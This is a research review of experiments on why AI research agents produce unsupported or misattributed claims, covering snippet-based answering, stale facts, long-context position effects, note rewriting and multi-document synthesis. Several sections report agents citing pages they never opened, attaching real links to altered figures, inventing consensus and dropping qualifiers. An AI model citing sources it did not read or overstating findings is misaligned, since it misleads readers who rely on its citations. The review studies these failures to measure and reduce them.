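Poor handling of sources was rarely a report's only error. This happened in 3 of Step Deep Research's reports and none of Open Deep Research's. Yu and colleagues suggest that poor handling of sources can lead to unsupported claims in Step Deep Research. But 78% of that agent's reports with this error (18 of 23) also had unsupported claims, about the same as the 80% for all its reports. The link is stronger in Open Deep Research, where 9 of the 10 reports with this error also had unsupported claims, compared with 25% of all its reports. However, ten reports are too few to show whether one error caused the other.

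These figures don't show what share of errors came from bad pages. The judge looked at how the agent handled its sources and did not determine which pages were wrong. An agent can ignore a disagreement between two sources and still pick the right one, or rely on a single page that happens to be correct.

Still, bad pages can't explain most of the failures in the citation audits, including Onweller and colleagues' audit, where the share of claims that failed ranged from 23% for the best model to 76% for the worst. If a claim fails because the cited page does not contain it, an error on that page is not the reason. A bad page could be responsible only indirectly, for example if the agent took a false figure from a content farm and then cited the town's survey page. False claims copied from bad pages would mostly be among the claims that passed, and counting them would require checking a sample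 of those claims against independent sources.

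## Experiments on answering from search snippets

When a cited page does not contain the claim, the agent may have written the claim from a search snippet or from memory, then attached the link without opening the page. Because these links come from real search results, this behavior could cause many unsupported claims but few fabricated sources.

### Facts that changed after training

Walters and colleagues tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. The facts include sports transfers, deaths, company revenues and new clauses in US drug labels. Each has an old value and a current one, so a "stale" answer, which gives the old value, shows that the model missed the change. Depending on the prompt, the model had to give the value, check a claim, find the outdated line in a list of facts, or supply a quote or a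 citation.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, first answered with its normal live search. Luna and six configurations of open models then answered with frozen search results. For each of 223 facts, all seven received the same ten results and could open the linked pages. If the page with the right answer was not in the top ten, the researchers added it. Differences in search results therefore can't explain why one model did better than another with the frozen results.

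With the frozen results, models opened no page in anywhere from 2.6% of runs (gpt-oss-120b) to 76.0% (Qwen3-8B). Luna opened no page in 9.9% of its runs with frozen results and 53.6% of its runs with live search. How much a model reads therefore seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model. The live tool returned 23 results per search, which may have made Luna less likely to open pages, although the mix of prompts also differed between the two conditions.

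The runs without an opened page had more errors:

| Frozen results, all seven configurations | Opened no page | Opened a page but did not cite it | Cited a page it had opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Answers with a citation that its page contradicts | 6.4% (62 of 962) | 1.6% (11 of 683) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

The PayPal run from Luna's live search, described earlier, shows that opening the cited page isn't always enough. Luna's only query combined Alex Chriss's name with "CEO" and limited the search to PayPal's own site. That query favoured pages that linked him to the job, including old ones. The article Luna cited was out of date, so opening it would probably have confirmed the wrong claim. Luna needed to search for PayPal's current chief executive without naming one, or to open a newer page.

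Weaker models both opened fewer pages and made more mistakes, so the rates in the table don't show that skipping pages causes errors. Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and had the highest rate of contradicted citations (9.4%), while Luna usually opened a page and had the lowest (1.0%). If opening a page made no difference to any model and the seven configurations contributed equally, their overall rates would still produce contradicted citations in about 6.3% of answers without an opened page and 3.4% of the others. The observed rates were 6.4% and 2.1%, so differences between models could account for more than half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the configurations did not contribute equally.

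The rate of stale answers also depended on the subject of the question. Of the 87 stale answers given without opening a page, 53 came from open models answering questions about sports. Without the open models' sports runs, the stale rates would be about 3.1% when the model opened no page and 1.2% when it cited a page it had opened. Some questions were also harder for every model. Prompts that Luna answered with a stale value in live search led to stale answers in 13% of the frozen runs, compared with 5% for the other prompts.

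### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues then controlled whether the model saw the page. They took 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player still played for a former club, and asked three models whether each was accurate. They gave the models either no evidence, the ten search results with tools to open pages, or the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt.

| Stale claims the model endorsed | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
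|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages available to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

This is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself on the same claims. Gemma never opened a page in the search condition, and its errors disappeared when it was given one. But the models also no longer had to search, and they no longer saw the other search results, some of which mentioned the old club. This simpler input may explain part of the improvement.

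Qwen3-8B still endorsed eight stale claims when the right page was in its prompt, and 12 of 49 when the prompt also asked for sources. Its drop from 16 to 8 could be due to chance. It endorsed fewer stale claims with no evidence than with the page, perhaps because without evidence it rejected claims or declined to verify them. Relying on snippets can't explain failures that occur with the page in the prompt. Layer-by-layer readings of the models suggest that they can still favor the old club even after the page has raised the new club's score.

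Walters and colleagues also tested whether models lose track of the question while they read. They reran 157 failed checks in which the model had to find the outdated line in a list, and repeated the full prompt after every page it opened. The models got 41 of them right (26%). The recovery rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemma without reasoning to 57% for Gemma with reasoning, which had only seven failures. Without reasoning, Gemma often opened no page, so it may rarely have received the reminder. The researchers don't report rerunning the failures without the reminder, so some of the 41 might have succeeded on a second try anyway. They also did not rerun successful checks, where the reminder might have turned some right answers wrong.

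### Unopened pages in long reports

The same habit appears in long reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked whether several systems had opened the pages they cited. In reports on 65 questions from ResearcherBench, a set of research questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of the reports it opened none. It worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family, opened 28%.

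Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 fetched only 2.3% and 0.9% of the pages they cited, but these figures may understate how much they read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much of each page the models received without fetching it. QUEST, an open research agent, visited 74% of its cited pages, but the model that wrote the report never saw them in full. A separate model read each page and passed on only selected evidence and a short summary.

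An agent can also use a search result and cite a different one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* examined 613 people's donated conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some claims in the answers matched search results that the answers did not cite.

These studies suggest that agents rely on unopened pages when writing reports as well as short answers, but the error rates that Walters and colleagues measured don't carry over to reports. Walters and colleagues chose facts that had recently changed, so that the model's memory would often be wrong, and each fact had one clear value. Their count of bad citations also leaves out pages that merely omit the claim, and the 100 words an agent has seen don't show what the rest of the page contains. Their 6.4% rate therefore can't be compared with the failure rates in Onweller and colleagues' audit of reports.

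The question format may also have kept error rates low. Most prompts required a fixed answer line, which usually let the model say it could not verify the claim. In a test without search, adding this line lowered the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Users who request a report seldom give the agent that option explicitly for each claim.

### What a snippet leaves out

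A snippet may not contain the answer. Walters and colleagues searched the snippets for each fact's current value and found it for only 5 of 62 drug-label facts (8%), compared with 45 of 50 financial facts (90%). A new clause in a drug label is often deep in a long document, so a short snippet is unlikely to include it.

Sports facts had a different problem. The snippets contained the player's current club for 72% of facts and the old club for 70%, so many sets of results must have contained both. Each result had only a title, an address and a snippet, so unless these mentioned a date, a model had little to help it decide which club was newer. Opening the player's Wikipedia page would usually have settled this, because the first line often gives the current club.

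In research reports, the text missing from a snippet is often a condition on a finding. Without that condition, a claim can be too broad, as when the Port Ansel snippet omits the words about water meters.

Singha Roy and colleagues measured this kind of overstatement, which they call smoothing. They extracted the main conclusions of each report and collected evidence for and against them from all the documents the report cited. GPT-5 then scored each conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion lacks an important qualification or has a more serious problem.

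Luna and Sonnet 5 wrote new reports on 61 of the questions in an experiment on whether reading more would help. For one set of reports, the model could not search but received the full text of every document its original report had cited. For another, it could still search and was told to state the conditions of each result and not to generalize beyond them. For a third, it received both the full documents and the instructions.

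| Conclusions with a score of 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Full documents alone helped only a little. The improvement was much larger when the model was also told to keep the conditions, so access to the text is only part of the solution. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reading, because the models with full documents also didn't have to search and wrote longer reports. The judge seems rather strict, since one of the human annotators gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the sampled conclusions that the judge had scored that high. This makes the absolute levels uncertain but matters less for comparing the experimental setups.

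One of Luna's reports compared LIMO and s1, two papers on training language models to reason. With web search, Luna wrote that LIMO appeared stronger on benchmarks overall. With the full papers, it wrote that LIMO reported higher scores but that the two studies had tested their models differently, so the results did not establish that LIMO was better. The researchers picked this example by hand, but it shows the kind of detail a snippet of a results section can easily omit.

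### Reasons to use snippets

Snippets are still much better than no search. Gemma 4 31B opened no page in 65% of its frozen runs, yet search raised its accuracy at checking claims from 46% to 77%. For stable facts, *Look It Up* (2025) recommends limiting a model to one precise search, because this improves accuracy at low cost. When the information was changing quickly, each additional search helped less.

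Opening pages uses more data than reading search snippets. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, ran 100 queries and fetched the top five results for each. For a typical query, the pages contained 761 kilobytes of HTML, but the model used only 7.1 kilobytes of selected text, about 0.9% of the total. Automated blocks prevented access to about 19% of the pages.

Older links are even harder to open. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) tried to fetch the sources cited in earlier answers to ExpertQA questions. Of 6,156 claim-source pairs, 11.0% had a dead link, and another 36.4% failed for reasons such as blocks and server errors. An agent with fresh search results should fail less often, but if it were allowed to cite only pages it had opened, it would still lose some good sources.

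A short text can also work better than a whole page if it is relevant to the question. Hua and Xiao tested answers to 600 questions from CRAG, a set of questions with web pages as sources, and varied how much text the model received. At lengths from 256 to 6,144 tokens, answers were 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate with passages chosen for the question than with whole pages. The chosen passages also led to more accurate answers than search-engine snippets at every length tested. Whole pages fill the available space with unrelated text, while a search engine's snippet may omit the relevant sentence. Hua and Xiao call the result preliminary, and they have an interest in it because they are proposing a system that delivers such passages.

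Copied passages can also be accurate sources for notes, as the traces by Hirsch and colleagues showed. Snippets from unopened pages may even help an agent learn to search. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small research agent with rewards for finding useful evidence. When they also rewarded searches whose unopened results had useful evidence in their snippets, the agent's average score on four benchmarks rose from 60.4 to 61.7. The gain is small, and the benchmarks mainly measure how well a report covers its subject, not how well its sources support it.

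## Experiments on evidence in long inputs

An agent that opens full pages avoids the gaps in snippets, but its context may then contain the sentence with the right figure along with perhaps 100,000 words about other things. Researchers test whether models still use such a sentence by putting a known piece of evidence in an input and changing its position or the text around it.

### Moving the right passage

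In the best-known test, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The rest were the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Accuracy was highest when the passage with the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle.

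GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on where the right passage appeared. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages at all. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%. The comparison with no passages is slightly unfair, because when the model had passages, the prompt told it to use only those and not its memory. But some models also missed the middle of a list of random codes, where they only had to copy the code paired with a given one, so difficulty in understanding the passages can't be the whole explanation.

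*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B lost much less information from the middle of long inputs after training on questions about short segments placed throughout texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The effect of a fact's position also changes in longer inputs. With up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally favoured the text nearest the end and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

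In short inputs, the position of the evidence now makes little difference to large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Two points is about ten questions, so chance could account for much of the gap in the large models. Most models still scored slightly better when the evidence was at either end of the input. The scores of DeepSeek's models varied even less with position when they reasoned at length before answering.

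However, this version was easier than the original because it used random passages instead of near-matches. Its inputs were also far shorter than an agent's context, so it can't rule out larger position effects in long research runs.

Position may matter less with real search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position had only marginal effects in practical retrieval, where the same bias affects both distracting and useful passages. In Zhu and colleagues' planted-document experiment, the rank of a false document also made almost no difference.

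### Different wording and similar passages

Many tests of long inputs hide one sentence in a text and ask a model to find it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticizes this method because the sentence is unrelated to the text around it and can carry only a little information. The question also often repeats words from the sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words.

A benchmark called NoLiMa removes most of these shared words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

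Small models become less accurate on this test as inputs grow. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

Stronger models can find clearly distinct facts in very long inputs. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens).

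A research agent's context is harder to search than random text because a search engine chose most of its pages for their resemblance to the question. *UNREAL* (2026) compared retrieved and random passages on NoLiMa, always including the right passage. Distracting passages found by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. This may partly explain why Onweller and colleagues saw pass rates fall as agents made more tool calls.

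Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) report in *Context Rot* that models become less reliable at even very simple tasks as inputs get longer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. Their employer, Chroma, sells a database for retrieving selected passages, so it benefits if models handle long inputs badly.

### Adding length and nothing else

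More text usually brings more distraction, so the tests above don't isolate the effect of length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate it with maths, coding, multiple-choice and simple addition problems. They put the information needed for each problem first, then filler, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the information word for word, to check that it could still find it.

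With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so the model could not use it. After masking, the only difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question. The researchers could mask the filler only in open models, so the table shows GPT-4o's results with spaces.

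| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 masked tokens | GPT-4o, no filler | GPT-4o, 30,000 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths word problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |

Input length alone clearly hurt the small model's performance. GPT-4o's performance fell much less, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths problems. The published results for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for addition and coding are identical at every length. Comparable tests of 2026 models would be more useful, since GPT-4o is old.

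Distance doesn't explain all of the loss either. When Du and colleagues put the spaces first and the information directly before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

These problems also require more reasoning than a typical sentence in a report. Llama could still copy the information almost perfectly but often failed to work out the answer from it. If agents behave the same way, a long context should cause few errors in a sentence they can copy from a source, such as "38 percent of Port Ansel households cut their water use". It should cause more errors in a sentence that says how many percentage points higher the share was among households with a meter, which they may have to calculate.

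### Why more text might cause errors

When a model writes a word, it gives each earlier token a weight and draws mainly on the tokens with high weights. This process is called attention, and in each attention calculation the weights add up to 1. In a simplified case, one relevant token scores $d$ points higher than each of $N$ irrelevant ones, and its weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-d}}$$

With $d = 8$, the relevant token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. If a token from a similar passage, such as another town's water survey, scores as high as the relevant one, it takes as much weight as about 3,000 irrelevant tokens, even in a short input.

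A real model makes many such calculations in every layer, so it can often still pick out the right token. Attention spread over more text can't explain the masked test result, because the filler got no weight in that test. Du and colleagues connect their results with earlier work that attributes the problem to models being trained more on some positions than others.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes research showing that tokens near the start or end of an input get extra attention regardless of their relevance. The first few tokens can receive a lot of attention even when they are meaningless.

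Researchers disagree about what causes this bias. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the model's structure before any training. In its measurements of a small Qwen model, the disadvantage of the middle increased during the first 100 training steps. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the bias to the training tasks. In their experiments, training on tasks that required recall over long stretches of text favoured the beginning, training on tasks that mostly needed recent text favoured the end, and training on a mixture produced the U-shape. Both explanations could be partly right. Whatever the cause, the nearly flat curves of large models suggest that later training or greater size can mostly overcome the bias in short inputs.

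Some experimental evidence also suggests that position handling contributes to the losses. On the NoLiMa test at 32,000 tokens, adjusting Qwen2.5-7B's position encoding to suit each question raised its accuracy from 17.2% to 29.1%. The text was the same, so without the adjustment the model had failed to use evidence that it could have used.

### Citations in long inputs

A model can answer correctly without using the evidence, so some benchmarks also score citations. *LongCite* (2024) introduced LongBench-Cite, in which a model answers a question about a long text and cites sentences from the text to support each statement in its answer. GPT-4o judges citation recall and precision. The benchmark also records the length of the cited passages, because a model could otherwise get high recall by citing the whole text. *L-CiteEval* (2024) scores citations in much the same way.

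Both benchmarks check what the model wrote, so neither citation score penalizes an answer for leaving out an important fact. Banerjee and colleagues can detect missing evidence because they plant the evidence themselves. They hid two lines in book texts of up to a million characters, then asked the model a question and had it give the number of every line its answer was based on. For example, one line might say that Stuart has been vegan for years, while the other gives the general knowledge that brandade contains fish. The question is then who can't eat brandade.

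| Model | Cited the line about the person | Cited the connecting line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

Sonnet 4.5's low figure for the connecting line doesn't prove that it overlooked the line, since it may have already known what brandade contains and not needed the text. The line about the person is a better test, because a model can't know an invented character's diet from training. Sonnet 4.5 missed that line about a third of the time.

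Some answers were right without complete citations. GLM-5.2 answered correctly in 79% of cases, and in 73% it also cited the evidence correctly. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 28% and 8%.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with sets of 11 research papers. Each question identified one paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. With all 11 papers in the context, five models averaged 0.59 to 0.70 out of 1, as scored by a model judge. When a search program selected three paragraphs from the same papers, the best scores were 0.51 to 0.57. The comparison used only 38 answerable questions, but every model did better with the longer input.

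The short excerpts probably did worse partly because a paragraph on its own rarely shows who wrote it. Adding the paper's title and abstract to the excerpts helped four of the five models. An agent that keeps only excerpts could credit a method to the wrong author, a mistake Li, Zeng and colleagues found in an OpenAI report.

### Missing evidence and mixed-up sources

Overlooking a source and confusing it with another should cause different errors. If an agent overlooks the Port Ansel survey, its report will probably omit the 38 percent figure or state that it found none. If it confuses the survey with one from another town, it may report that town's 45 percent and link to Port Ansel's page. Overlooking a source can also lead to an unsupported claim if the model fills the gap from memory. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models relied more on memory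 as inputs grew.

In the 11-paper test, models declined to answer five to seven of the 38 answerable questions (13 to 18%), even though the right paper was in the context.

Many omissions originate in the search, before the model reads anything. Banerjee and colleagues used a standard search program to select ten excerpts from 609 news articles for each question, which required two to four facts to answer. The excerpts contained at least one necessary fact for 82% of questions but all the necessary facts for only 19%. An agent that searches repeatedly should do better, but if it finds only two of three facts, the third was never in its context for the model to overlook.

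There is less evidence about models mixing up sources. Models can hardly make this error in most planted-sentence tests, because the surrounding text has no competing answer. They can make it in tests with similar passages, but those tests usually record only whether the answer was right.

Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. Without the reasoning, the model failed to compare or reconcile conflicting passages in 25 cases and missed the most relevant passage in 18. The cause was unclear in the other 22. The number of conflicts is surprisingly high for passages chosen at random, so the conflict category may be rather loose. The sample leaves out errors that extended reasoning didn't fix.

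These experiments therefore explain gaps in reports better than they explain claims that the reports' sources don't support. In Zhan and colleagues' traces, agents that ignored more of their retrieved material didn't tend to make more unsupported claims, which fits this view. Long inputs full of similar pages may still cause wrong attributions, but measuring this would require recording which passage each wrong answer came from.

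### Shortening and rewriting the notes

Agents avoid very long contexts by cutting or summarizing their own history. Summarizing preserves more information than cutting, but the model can change that information as it writes the summary.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such changes in a related task, repeated editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list sorted by date. Each edit takes place in a new session where the model sees only the current version. After every pair, a program compares the result with the original.

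Between the second and 20th edits, the documents' similarity scores fell from 96.8% to 80.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 94.3% to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, and from 94.2% to 73.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. The average loss across all 19 models was about half after 20 edits.

Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000 tokens. Related files that the task didn't require also lowered scores, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them, although Laban and colleagues used a basic setup, and a specialized agent might well do better.

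About 80% of the damage came suddenly, from pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Many other pairs left the document almost intact. About half of the GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 runs had at least one such failure within 20 edits. Someone who checked a few edits and found them accurate could easily miss a damaging one.

These rates don't apply directly to research agents, which may condense their notes only two or three times. The edits were also supposed to preserve everything, unlike a summary. But the models couldn't check the current version against the original, much as an orchestrator that receives only notes can't check them against the original pages. Tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying material were among the hardest, and agents do much the same when they organize notes from many pages.

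Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. If the same is true of research notes, stronger models will leave fewer gaps but may still change figures. The original link can remain beside a changed figure, so the report would cite a real page for a number that isn't on it.

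## Experiments on combining several documents

An agent can copy every figure correctly and still write a false sentence by combining facts from different studies. Suppose a 12-week walking programme lowered blood pressure by 8 points in a trial of 120 adults with high blood pressure, and a separate survey of 45,000 adults found that daily walkers had blood pressure 2 points lower than other people. An agent that reads both might write, "In a study of 45,000 adults, walking lowered blood pressure by 8 points." Neither study found this, and the sentence makes the trial's result look much more certain than a sample of 120 people can justify.

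Let $N(x)$ mean that study $x$ had 45,000 participants, and $E(x)$ that it found an 8-point drop. The mistake is to treat the left side here as if it implied the right:

$$\exists x\,N(x) \wedge \exists y\,E(y) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists x\,\bigl(N(x) \wedge E(x)\bigr)$$

The left side means that one study had 45,000 participants and that the same or a different study found the drop, whereas the right side means that a single study did both.

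The same two studies can go wrong in several ways:

| Type of error | What the report says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped figures | The trial found an 8-point drop in 45,000 adults | The sample size belongs to the survey |
| Joined populations | Research on 45,120 adults found an 8-point drop | The report treats two different groups as one |
| Dropped qualifier | Walking lowers blood pressure by 8 points | Everyone in the trial had high blood pressure |
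| Consensus no source states | Studies agree that walking lowers blood pressure | The survey can't show that walking caused the difference |
| One citation for two findings | Both results, stated correctly, with a link to the trial only | The survey's result has no source |

### People who share a name

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested whether models mix up facts about people who share a name. They gave models five 100-word Wikipedia passages and had them write a cited biography of someone with a shared name. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man known for American football.

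A common way to score such a text is to split it into a set $A$ of single facts and count how many the knowledge source $C$ supports. Chiang and Lee instead group facts that a reader would think concern the same person, then check each group $A_i$ only against $C_i$, the page of the person it fits best.

$$\text{usual score} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a] \qquad \text{grouped score} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbb{1}[C_i \text{ supports } a]$$

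Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Llama 2 13B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 98.3% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Grouped score | 92.1% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| People a text seems to describe | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| People whose facts it uses | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu on the usual score but did worse on the grouped one. It copied sentences more closely, which kept the individual facts accurate, but its answers rarely made clear that these facts concerned different people. The passage titles often included a description, such as "(Swimmer)", that the models could use to tell people apart. A much larger Llama model scored barely higher in automatic evaluation.

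The inputs had only about 500 words, so a long context can't explain these errors. But the models are from 2023, and shared names are an unusually hard case. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) also found that models often merged facts about different people or things with the same name. In research reports, models might similarly confuse two trials of the same drug.

### Summaries of several documents

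Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested five models on news articles and conversations averaging about 750 words. These came from a collection whose creators had generated each document from a known list of points. The researchers gave a model 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents at a time and asked for bullet points on one subtopic. GPT-4o mini then compared each bullet point with the listed points on that subtopic. A bullet point that matched none of them counted as a hallucination.

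By this measure, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries was hallucinated. These figures greatly overstate how much the models invented. When the researchers read more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents, they found that most errors were points that were too general to be informative, repeated something or strayed from the subtopic. In the news summaries, misrepresented and fabricated details made up about 9 to 40% of the errors, depending on the model and the task. Even if 45% of all bullet points were errors, about 4 to 18% of all bullet points would misrepresent or fabricate details. The automatic check also rejected some correct bullet points because they combined two listed points.

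As the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, the summaries covered a substantially smaller share of the listed points. The hallucination rate usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, though it rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The study didn't test single documents, so it can't show whether going from one document to two increases errors.

In another condition, the models had to report only information found in more than one document. The hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher for news and 4 percentage points higher for conversations. In the news summaries that the researchers read, about 59 to 67% of the errors were claims that the documents did not share. A reader who had asked for shared information would wrongly think that several sources agreed on these claims.

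Belem and colleagues also asked the models to summarize subtopics that none of the documents discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Models generally made this mistake more often when they were given more documents.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models. In the closest test, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) gave 14 open models two accounts of the same subject and asked them to copy out the statements that were shared, conflicting or found in only one account. Gemma 4 31B did best overall. Its F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy, was 61% for shared statements and 49% for conflicting ones, but more than 75% for those found in only one account.

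Part of this gap may arise because a shared or conflicting item consists of two statements. A model that finds any one statement 75% of the time would find both only about 56% of the time if the two were independent. This could account for the score on shared statements, but probably not for all of the difficulty with conflicts. Even small models did much better when the researchers gave them a pair and asked how the two statements were related. The models therefore often failed to find matching statements that they could have recognized as a match. None of the models tested had more than 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning, so larger current models may do better.

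### Agreement that the sources don't show

A summary can also make sources appear to agree by leaving out a disagreement. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example about a drug recall. One document quotes the company, which blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while another reports that investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A model's summary mentioned only the supplier. It also included advice to patients from a third document, but cited only the first document for both claims.

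A model can also create a consensus by counting the same study twice. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical claims, such as the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They gave GPT-5.5 the main report of the STRIVE trial and asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial. It chose correctly in all ten calls. In separate calls, they gave it the main report with a later analysis of the same trial and asked it to judge the evidence as a whole. It marked the later analysis as independent support in all five calls. The results were the same for two other claims.

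The two tasks differ in more than whether the model has to combine evidence. In the first, the model could compare the two papers side by side, which may have made the answer easier to spot. Repeated calls with the same input add little information, so the result depends mainly on three claims. For two further claims, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five calls. It stopped making the mistake when the researchers added study identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial, and it still counted the independent trial. Smaller models had mixed results, and many of their answers were in an unusable format.

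### Conclusions broader than the papers

Models often drop qualifiers even when they summarize a single source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as broad if its subject named no quantity or specific group ("parental warmth is protective"), if it used the present tense, or if it recommended an action.

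In one example, the abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B generated the claim that the drug was an effective and safe treatment for these patients, omitting the doses and the 26-week period.

20% of the medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 65 to 80% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, depending on the prompt. Compared with the abstracts, the share was 26 to 67 percentage points higher in DeepSeek's summaries and 56 to 73 points higher in LLaMA 3.3's. In the Claude models' summaries, it ranged from 1 point lower to 20 points higher. Some of the models also summarized 100 medical articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in experts' summaries.

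The count depends heavily on verb tense. For the four older models, the published breakdown has the same number of summaries with a new broad conclusion as summaries that changed from the past to the present tense, under every prompt. If a paper's finding is that coffee "did not" increase irregular heartbeats, writing that it "does not" makes a broader claim, but many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Their percentages therefore show how often models changed the scope of a conclusion, which is probably more often than they misled anyone.

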